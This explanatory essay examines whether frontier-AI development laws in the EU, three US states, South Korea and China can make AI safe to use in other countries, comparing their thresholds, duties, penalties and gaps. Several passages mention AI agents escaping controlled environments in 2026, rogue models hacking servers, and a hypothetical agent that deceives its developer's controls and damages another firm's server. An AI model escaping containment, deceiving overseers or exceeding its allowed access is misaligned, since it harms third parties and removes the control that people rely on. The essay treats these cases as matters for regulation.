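# Can national rules on AI development make frontier AI safe to use in every country?

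## The claim and the steps it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that run on them. Companies in very few countries make these models, but people use them almost everywhere. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of that year, and in 26 economies the share exceeded 30%. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st at 31.3%. Many users therefore live in countries whose governments have no domestic frontier developer to regulate.

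This mismatch makes one idea attractive. If the few producing countries regulate development well, everyone else might get safe models without having to write or enforce such rules themselves. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. Only a few countries host the companies that build frontier models.
2. Those countries can regulate the companies, whose offices, staff and computers lie within reach of their courts and inspectors.
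3. Regulation of development makes the models safer.
4. People in every country use those same models.
5. So regulation in a few countries makes the use of frontier AI safer in every country.

Air travel is the natural comparison, since passengers in a country that builds no airliners still benefit from the checks that other countries impose on manufacturers. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) reports that people in the AI industry also have aviation in mind as a model, but their version includes an international body and globally agreed rules, both of which are missing from the five steps above.

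The premises also support only the conclusion that national rules can make frontier AI "safer", although people usually say "safe". To make it safe, the rules must be demanding enough to reduce harm to a level that the people affected would accept, and the premises don't guarantee that.

### What a frontier model is, and how it reaches its users

A frontier model is a very large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well across an enormous body of writing and code, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer uses examples and feedback to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it. The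 cost keeps the number of developers small, and universities have mostly stopped building these models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87 on their own and academia one.

Developers release models mainly as hosted services or as open-weight models. In a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Stanford HAI found that API access was the most common form of release in 2025, with 45 of the 95 models, and that open weights without restrictions on use came second.

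The form of release matters because a safeguard, any measure that lowers a model's risk, can be in three places: the weights (a trained habit of refusing), the hosting service (filters, account checks, monitoring) or the company (security against theft, staff who investigate incidents). A user abroad who logs in to a hosted service can benefit from all three, and the company can still repair a fault it discovers later. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards in the weights, and can try to remove those with further training. So "the same model" in the fourth premise is ambiguous, because two people in different countries may run identical weights with very different protection.

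### Where the developers are

The United States and China lead by a wide margin in two counts of AI models. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. OpenAI alone accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. "Notable" is broader than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being highly cited, and a country gets credit if even one author works at an institution there. A World Bank analysis with data to May 2026, summarised in VnEconomy's *Các mô hình AI trên thế giới*, attributes 50% of models to the United States, 24% to China, 5.2% to the United Kingdom, 3.1% to Canada and no more than 2.3% to any other listed economy.

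In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones, but estimates of the gap varied with the measure used. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. The firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at just 3% in early October. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) traces that figure to LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which the best Anthropic model scored 83.4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's scored 81.1. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese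 AI?* adopts the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag by around seven months on average, then adds two months because American companies often hold their best models back before release.

The strength of the argument depends on how strictly "frontier" is defined. If it covers only the very best models, one government could regulate nearly all of the developers, so the premise about regulating them looks strong. But the premise that everyone uses the same models then looks weak, because many people use other ones. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and its use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. If "frontier" also includes the Chinese developers, the regulated models could cover far more of the world's use, but only if two rival governments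 both regulate well. Their tasks would also differ, since Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

Figures on use outside those countries are mixed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models, Chinese laboratories generated 73% of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) in the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, and American ones 19%. Yet American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) relays both figures. The first probably reflects programmers who can switch models in minutes, and the second members of the public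 who install one app and keep it. The premise that most people use a few American products is roughly right for the public, except in countries where those products are hard to get, but it is much weaker for software that runs on a model its users never see.

The list of producing countries could also grow. Governments increasingly want "sovereign" AI under their own control, though Stanford HAI finds that advanced development and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a few countries. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports President Putin's call in November for more support for Russian-built models. It also reports on a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which says a country can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build its own. Building is the hard option, and only seven countries had a model among the top 200 in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. The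 seventh, Israel, trailed the American frontier by 11 months. The United States and China together hosted 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. The assumption that only a few countries produce the models looks safe at the frontier for the next couple of years, but less safe for models a year behind it.

### Rules on building and rules on using

A development rule is a legal duty on the company that trains a model, and may concern training, testing, security or release. A use rule is a legal duty on those who apply a model to some task, such as hiring or diagnosis. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, complains that talk of "regulating AI" conflates the two, so that development rules seem more credible because use rules are evidently feasible. One statute can contain both kinds, as the EU's AI Act does in covering development, deployment, distribution and use.

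Suppose a hospital in Brazil uses an American model to help read scans. An American development rule could require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities and protect its weights from theft. But only a Brazilian use rule could determine whether a doctor must check each result and what a patient can do about a wrong one. Brazil can make such a rule without anybody's permission because the hospital is in Brazil. No Brazilian rule about hospitals, however, would change how the developer trained the model.

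The claim that national rules on AI development can make frontier AI safe to use in every country is more plausible for faults that a model has wherever it runs, such as a tendency to help users make weapons, than for faults that arise when a model is poorly suited to its task. For example, a model can pass every test in its home country, and an employer can still use it to reject job applicants unfairly.

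### Two meanings of "safe"

Suppose a mother in Lima asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, and the answer is twice the right dose. Any resulting harm comes from her own use of the model. A model is safe in use if it does acceptably little harm of this kind to its users and anyone else their use affects.

Suppose a pensioner in the same city, who has never used a chatbot, loses his savings to a caller who speaks in his grandson's voice. The caller is in another country and made the voice with an AI model that no one in Peru uses. This is cross-border harm, which reaches people in a country whether or not that country uses or permits the model. Computer intrusions can work the same way. In November 2026 the College Board, which runs the main American university entrance test, confirmed that hackers had broken into a system for student accounts and aid applications. Xinhua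 reports that early findings suggest the hackers used an open-source AI tool called ARTEX. Xinhua does not report that the attackers were abroad, but refusing to use ARTEX would not have protected the students whose details may have leaked.

The claim requires much less if "safe" means safe to use. Then only the models that people in a country actually use matter, and a reckless developer elsewhere is relevant only once someone in that country adopts its product. If "safe" means that no country suffers harm from any model, every model capable enough to do damage across a border matters, wherever it is. These models include all those in the first group, so if the claim holds in the stronger sense it also holds in the weaker one, but the reverse is not true.

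Partial coverage can also greatly reduce harm from ordinary use while doing little to prevent deliberate misuse. Suppose development rules cover the models behind 90% of a country's AI use and halve the harm those models do. If all models were equally harmful to begin with, harm from use falls by 45%. But a gang of fraudsters will look for the model that refuses the fewest requests. If one good enough model is outside the rules, the rules may do nothing for the gang's victims.

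Where the models outside the rules are weaker, rules on the leading developers still give banks and hospitals time to prepare before those models catch up, perhaps half a year or more if the estimates of China's lag are a guide. Some cross-border harm also starts with the leading developers. Chee and colleagues trace much of the current argument over regulation to revelations of rogue AI models hacking servers, and a rule in the country where a company develops its models applies directly to that company if one of them does this.

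Those who defend the claim and those who doubt it are partly answering different questions, and could both be right. One question is whether businesses can depend on a model, and the other is whether governments need to fear an attack from abroad. Governance researchers such as Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) defend the claim, at least in part, in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They see domestic law as a key part of international regulation and expect frontier rules to let businesses use the models without worrying about safety. Koonin doubts the claim because he holds that no jurisdiction can on its own constrain what capabilities exist. The French AI safety centre CeSIA also doubts it, and in its textbook chapter *International Governance* answers "no, not effectively" to the question of whether countries can just regulate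 AI within their own borders.

### The conditions

Spelled out, the argument depends on seven conditions.

1. The rule improves the model. A duty to publish a safety plan may leave the weights and the filters exactly as they were.
2. The developer sells the improved version abroad, and does not keep a cheaper or less guarded one for markets where the law asks for less.
3. The model's safety holds there. It has to survive a change of language, and of setting: advice that suits a clinic in Boston may mislead a nurse who has other drugs on the shelf.
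4. Governments can bind foreign developers. Otherwise a country's rules stop at its own companies, while its people go on using models from elsewhere.
5. The producing countries' rules are compatible, so that a developer can meet all of them with one model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have an international agency harmonise and monitor the domestic regimes.
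6. Outsiders do not undo the gain, whether by releasing comparable models without safeguards, by stripping the safeguards from open weights, or by competing so hard that governments relax their rules.
7. Other countries keep access to the regulated models.

Several of these match the reasons researchers give for going beyond national rules. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists four reasons: harm that crosses borders, companies' freedom to move to where the rules are lightest, governments' unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for different countries' systems to work together.

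Judging the seven conditions one at a time can make the claim look more likely than it is, because all of them have to hold. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven would hold would be slightly less than half. Real conditions are neither independent nor all-or-nothing (a rule can improve a model somewhat, in most languages), so this calculation only illustrates the risk of relying on a long chain of conditions.

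A country may not need every step to hold for its people to use AI safely. If they mostly use hosted models from one well-regulated country, the rule must make those models safer, and the safer version must be the one sold to them, remain safe where they use it, and stay available. Developers elsewhere and incompatible rules matter only to the extent that people use other models. Protecting every country from cross-border harm, by contrast, would require governments to bind every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model and prevent outsiders from undoing the result.

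A country that loses access to a model can still be exposed to AI risks, because its people do not stop using AI. DeepSeek's share is high in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, which are among the places where Microsoft says American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. However good American development rules became, many users there would still be using a model that those rules did not cover.

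## What national rules require of frontier developers

For national rules on AI development to make frontier AI safe in every country, they must first make the model itself safer. By the end of 2026, the EU, South Korea, China and three American states had passed binding rules that apply to developers of large models, and the US federal government had added two voluntary arrangements. The European, Korean and American statutes all require developers to assess severe risks and prepare for serious incidents, but they differ in which models they cover and in whether anyone other than the developer decides what level of safety is sufficient.

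### How each regime works

Most of these rules apply once training has used a certain amount of computing power, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). A developer can estimate this number before training begins, so it knows whether a rule will apply. A company training a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about a month and California's threshold of 10^26 after nine and a half months.

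The EU's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and more on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The general-purpose rules began to apply in August 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build products on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations (LexisNexis, 2025). For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

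A Code of Practice gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then tests for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. If the risk exceeds that level, the signatory has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

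AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Californian law, in force since January 2026. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. With each new model, a frontier developer must publish a short transparency report covering details such as the release date, the intended uses and the languages the model supports. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

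A frontier developer counts as "large", and has considerably more duties, if its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it judges whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it secures unreleased weights. The framework must also cover the risks of models it uses only internally. The company must send California a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

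New York and Illinois largely copied this law. The New York version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and SB 315 in Illinois takes effect the same day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that all three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The two newer laws cut the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that no other state does this.

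Earlier versions of the other two bills also included audits. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the sponsors of SB 53 dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, to meet opponents' concerns. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final text omits audits and whistleblower protections. The Illinois bill, which included audits, passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

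South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under a decree, the Act's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet further criteria. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and run a system for handling incidents. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

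China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. China's rules have no compute threshold. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and file details with the regulator, in practice before launch. The Measures also restrict political content, and since September 2025 separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated material. Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity and data, and regulators can suspend a service. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, list an AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 among China's measures of September 2026. Its two predecessors were guidance without penalties.

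The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Latham & Watkins, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is also voluntary, so a company that breaks it would be embarrassed but not fined.

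| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Stage | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model; presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Documentation; for systemic risk, also testing, mitigation, security and incident reports | Before and after release in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Internal use and release; some duties from the start of training | $1 million per violation |
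| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Close to California's, with incident reports in 72 hours | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats (Latham & Watkins) |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Close to New York's, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly audit; framework and audit from 2028 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
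| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations and further criteria | Risk assessment and reduction, incident handling | Whole life of the model | 30 million won |
| China's generative AI rules | Service offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, filing, content limits, labels | Public launch and operation | Fines under older laws; suspension of the service |
| US federal arrangements | The company's consent | Government review; internal controls and outside audit | New models (order); company-wide (accord) | None |

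Sources disagree about New York's penalty cap in the table. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation and mentions no higher limit for repeat offenders. The difference hardly matters for a large developer, because a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of €600 million, several hundred times the top penalty in any of the three states.

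### One model, seven answers

A hypothetical company has a turnover of €1 billion and offers a model worldwide as a hosted service. It trained the model with 3×10^25 operations, which is three times the EU's threshold and less than a third of California's.

In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. It can argue that the model is less capable than that amount of computation suggests and so poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the company must meet all the obligations in Article 55, and it can be fined up to €30 million for a breach.

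Under California law the model doesn't count as a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to produce a framework, transparency report or incident report for it. The same is true in New York and Illinois. In South Korea the model falls below the threshold for safety duties, but the company must still tell Korean users that they are dealing with generative AI. In China the company must complete the assessment and filing if it offers a model of any size to the public, but it has no duties if it stays out of the Chinese market. The White House accord doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, and the federal review is optional.

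Under California's SB 53, this model could become a frontier model without a new training run, because the law also counts operations spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Another 8×10^25 operations of that kind would be enough, bringing the total to 1.1×10^26. If the company has also trained a bigger model that qualifies, it is already a frontier developer, and the law's whistleblower protections cover employees who report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, including this one. The law encourages but doesn't require such a company to report incidents involving its smaller models.

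When someone in Nairobi uses this model, only EU law requires the company to have tested it for severe risks, and only if the company does business in the EU.

People disagree about which threshold is better. LexisNexis, citing Epoch AI, reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Large 2 had already passed the EU's threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, but it had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would spare developers of mid-range models a lot of paperwork and let officials concentrate on the few models that are qualitatively new.

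Computing power is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and may then need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. For cross-border harm, the EU's lower computing threshold seems safer because it leaves fewer capable models outside the rules for criminals to use.

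Under California's revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still face only the lighter duties, which don't require a framework or a published assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Duties that can change the model

A rule makes a model safer when it leads someone to change the weights, improve the filters, tighten security or delay a release. Testing is only the first step. If a developer finds that its model will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the public is no safer until the developer retrains the model or blocks those answers.

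Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for systemic risks and mitigate them. South Korea's law also requires companies to identify risks and reduce them. Neither law sets a numerical limit on how much risk may remain. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company sets that limit itself but must justify it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

China comes closest to a fixed test. In 2024 its standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document for companies preparing security assessments. The document calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and expects at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. A developer whose model falls short has to filter or retrain it, so the rule can change what users get. But the unacceptable answers include political speech that the government dislikes, as well as discrimination and other content that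 most countries would call harmful. A model could also pass this test and still be good at writing malicious code.

California's framework requirement makes a developer describe its approach to mitigation and then "comply with" its own description, but it doesn't set any particular level of safety. If a company writes that it will withhold any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and then releases one, the Attorney General can sue. There would be very little to sue over if the company had written only that it would consider further safeguards. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

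This makes the rule better at stopping developers from quietly lowering their standards than at getting them to raise them. The legislators were fairly open about that. They said their intent was "to create more transparency" and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats the sentence almost word for word.

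Illinois's audit adds an outside check, mostly on compliance. The auditor must see unredacted documents, report every material deviation from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but an auditor could still certify perfect compliance with a weak framework. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since few accountants know AI safety and few AI safety researchers have experience with formal audits.

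The remaining duties only require disclosure. They include the transparency reports, the documentation that EU providers give their business customers, China's labels and the ownership details that Illinois collects. Disclosure can still make models safer indirectly. A hospital group may refuse to buy a model with a poor test record, and a company that must publish its results may prefer to fix a problem before publishing. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a published assessment should be more reliable than ordinary marketing.

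However, disclosure has limits for people abroad. A health ministry in Peru can read a Californian developer's framework on the company's website, but the company may black out trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. Developers send summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers must list the languages a model supports in its transparency report, but they don't have to show that its safeguards work in each of them.

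### Models that never reach the market

The EU Act is essentially a product safety law, and its duties apply to models that a provider places on the market. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, points out that internal research models and pre-market tests are generally outside its scope, so the Act may not cover an incident in a company's own test environment. He finds the same weakness in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce systemic risks, because an internal model isn't part of the regulated service. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a forum post on the EU's plans, likewise describes models used exclusively for research, development or prototyping as exempt from the duties until their release.

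Huijts wrote after incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped from controlled environments. Such an escape is an unusually clear case of cross-border harm, because nobody anywhere was using the model as a product in the ordinary sense. A law that applies only once a product is sold will tend not to cover it.

If a developer intends to release a model in the EU, its duties begin before the launch date. Recital 114 calls for evaluation before a systemic-risk model first goes on the market, and the developer may have to notify the Commission while training is still under way. The rules still leave a gap, mainly for a model that a company never releases, or uses internally for months before deciding whether to release it.

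Even there, lawyers can argue about the boundary. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If a company keeps its best model in-house to write the code for its public chatbot, one lawyer might call that an internal process and another might call it essential to the chatbot. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, considers the question more urgent now that the general-purpose rules apply and several providers have signed the Code.

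California's law expressly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address it, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the regular summaries to the state cover only internal use. But the duty to report incidents is narrow. If an agent escaped from a hacking test, entered another firm's server and did $2 million of damage without hurting anyone, it would fall outside two branches of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The branch on loss of control requires death or bodily injury. The branch on harm from a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

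The company would have to report the escape only if the model had used deception to defeat the company's controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped through a gap in security without deception wouldn't qualify. So the state might learn of this escape from a later summary of internal risks or from a whistleblower, but quite possibly not from an incident report.

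### Where the rules agree and where they differ

In November 2026, Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of digital rules, published a comparison of 84 laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions, which it divided into 935 requirements. Frontier developers face a much shorter and less scattered list of rules than these totals suggest. Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions. They describe the United Kingdom as relying on its existing regulators, Singapore as relying on guidance for industry, and Japan as having an AI law that works through advice and publicity and doesn't penalise private companies.

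The rules that bind frontier developers cover largely the same worst outcomes. The American state laws list weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged, including its thresholds of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. Three of the four dangers in the EU's Code match those in the state laws, which do not include the fourth, harmful manipulation.

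The laws differ most in how they treat ordinary harm. If a chatbot gives a mother in Lima the wrong dose of paracetamol, the harm falls far outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, and a developer could fulfil every duty in that law without testing its model's medical advice. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider, since it includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, but only when they occur at scale. China's rules do cover everyday answers, but only for the Chinese public. The claim that national rules can make frontier AI safe in every country is easier to defend when it is about safety in use, but much of what these laws add is aimed at disasters, including those that cross borders.

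The rules also differ on whether they cover harm abroad. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", so a danger that appeared only in Swahili, or only in countries with weak banking systems, might not count. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no such limit, so sixty deaths in Peru would meet it just as sixty in Los Angeles would, although Peruvians could not bring a case under the law.

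Even where the laws impose the same duty, they differ in important details. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York 72 hours, while the EU's Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the kind of harm. Latham & Watkins think a developer with a compliance programme for California and New York could meet most of Illinois's requirements with modest adjustments. That helps companies, but it also suggests that the second and third state laws added little to what the first required, apart from the audit requirement.

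An unusual provision of California's SB 53 lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least equivalent to its own. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead, after which any failure to meet them violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California if it is strict enough to qualify.

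### Whether developers have changed what they do

No one has shown that the laws have changed any model. The existing comparisons measure legal texts. Prabhakar and colleagues, for instance, state that their framework doesn't estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes. Several companies have signed the EU's Code, which is some change in conduct, but a signature doesn't show whether a company then ran a test or added a safeguard that it would otherwise have skipped.

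The effect of these rules would be hard to detect even with better data, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53 itself. The law gives inconsistent and insufficient reporting as the reason to legislate. If a law requires what most companies already do, it mainly changes the behavior of companies that were lagging and keeps others from dropping their promises when a competitor pulls ahead. Outsiders can't easily observe either of these effects.

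The agents' escapes in 2026 are poor evidence for or against national rules. The European and Californian rules were in force at the time and didn't prevent them. But the European rules largely exclude internal tests, and the Californian ones let developers choose their own precautions, so this failure is roughly what one would expect. The escapes don't show what a duty to contain test agents properly would have achieved.

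It is also early to judge these rules. When 2026 ended, neither the New York nor the Illinois law had taken effect, and the Commission was still deciding how to enforce the Act. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) lists a consultation on the Commission's procedural rules among the events of October. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to produce yearly anonymised reports on critical safety incidents. A short report could mean that developers had become more careful, or only that few incidents met the narrow definition. The Illinois audits should be more informative, because an outsider with access to the unredacted documents will have to state whether the company did what its framework promised, but companies don't have to commission them until 2028.

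## Whether companies sell the regulated version everywhere

Even if a rule makes a model safer, someone in Nairobi benefits only if the company sells her the safer version. EU and Chinese rules don't require that, because they cover only what companies offer in those markets. California's law comes closer to covering exports, since a large developer needs a safety framework wherever its users live. But the company could in principle promise stronger safeguards in one market than in another. So the claim's second condition depends largely on a commercial decision about whether to sell the version built for a strict market everywhere or keep another version for everyone else.

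### How one market's rules reach other places

Vogel (1995) coined the term "California effect" in *Trading up* for the way strict rules can spread through trade. California has a large market and tends to set strict consumer and environmental rules, which carmakers must meet to sell there. If running two production lines costs more than fitting every car with the cleaner engine, drivers in other states get the cleaner engine too, even though their own states don't require it.

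*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries exporting more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. This is an association, and the exports may not be the cause. Cars are also a favourable case for this effect, because they are made on a production line.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), arguing that the EU can export its standards without other countries' cooperation. A shorter version of the article, *Exporting Standards* (2014), explains the conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, officials who can write and enforce good rules, and the will to make those rules strict. It also has to regulate something that can't easily move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Rules about what people buy are harder to escape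 than rules about capital, because a company can't move Europe's consumers the way investors can move their money to avoid a tax. Finally, the product or conduct must be "non-divisible", meaning that the company can't keep different standards in different markets or would lose money by doing so. The obstacle may be legal (two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe), technical or economic.

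If companies sell the regulated version everywhere, strict rules can spread without treaties or threats. A government can't stop this by passing a laxer rule, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too. But this reasoning applies only to rules that differ in strictness. If Chinese regulators want a chatbot to refuse a political question and customers abroad expect an answer, no single version will satisfy both.

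The Brussels effect is de facto when companies choose to apply EU rules elsewhere, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law. Bradford thinks the de facto effect often leads to the de jure one, because an exporter that already follows the EU's standard has a reason to lobby for it at home, so that competitors who don't export must also bear the cost. She also finds that the de facto effect often occurs alone. American rules on privacy and food safety, for example, stayed the same while much of global business adapted to the EU's.

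### One version or two

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides an AI company's choice into whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere or make a second one. A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant product outside the EU. The paper discusses the Commission's April 2021 draft, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models, but companies face the same choice under the final Act.

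In a simple model, a company sells the regulated version everywhere if applying a duty outside the regulated market costs less per year than keeping a separate version. The cost of applying the duty there includes the profit from any customers the company loses as a result. If keeping a separate version costs less, the company sells two versions. It leaves the regulated market if complying there costs more than it earns from that market.

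In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a rule requires a developer to train its model not to help anyone make a weapon. Selling that model outside the regulated market would cost the developer $20 million a year, because the model also refuses some harmless requests and a few customers would leave. Keeping a separate version for other markets would cost $60 million a year, because the developer would have to train, test and maintain two models. The developer therefore sells the regulated version everywhere and saves $40 million a year.

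The second duty requires a visible label on every image the model makes. Suppose that labels would also cost the company $20 million a year abroad (C), because advertisers there dislike them. Software that detects where a user is and switches the label off abroad would cost only $1 million a year (D). The company therefore sells a version without labels abroad and saves $19 million a year. C is the same for both duties, so the outcomes differ only because of D.

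The decision to leave the regulated market depends on the same numbers. If complying with the training duty there costs $50 million, staying costs $70 million in total, because the company must also pay the cheaper of C and D, which is $20 million. It should leave if it earns less than $70 million in that market. For the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as hiring software, the Commission put the added cost at no more than 6–10% of investment in development, although a study it had commissioned found up to 17%. A company that earns well in Europe would probably pay either amount to stay.

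The cost of following the rule abroad (C) is likely to grow with sales there, while the cost of a second version (D) stays roughly constant. Suppose D is $60 million and the training duty costs the company 1% of its revenue outside the regulated market. With $2 billion in revenue there, C is $20 million, so the company sells one version everywhere. With $8 billion, C is $80 million, so it sells two. This is why Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish the absolute size of the EU market, which keeps companies in it, from its size relative to other markets, which encourages them to sell one version. If AI use grows faster outside Europe than inside it, companies will have less incentive to apply European standards elsewhere.

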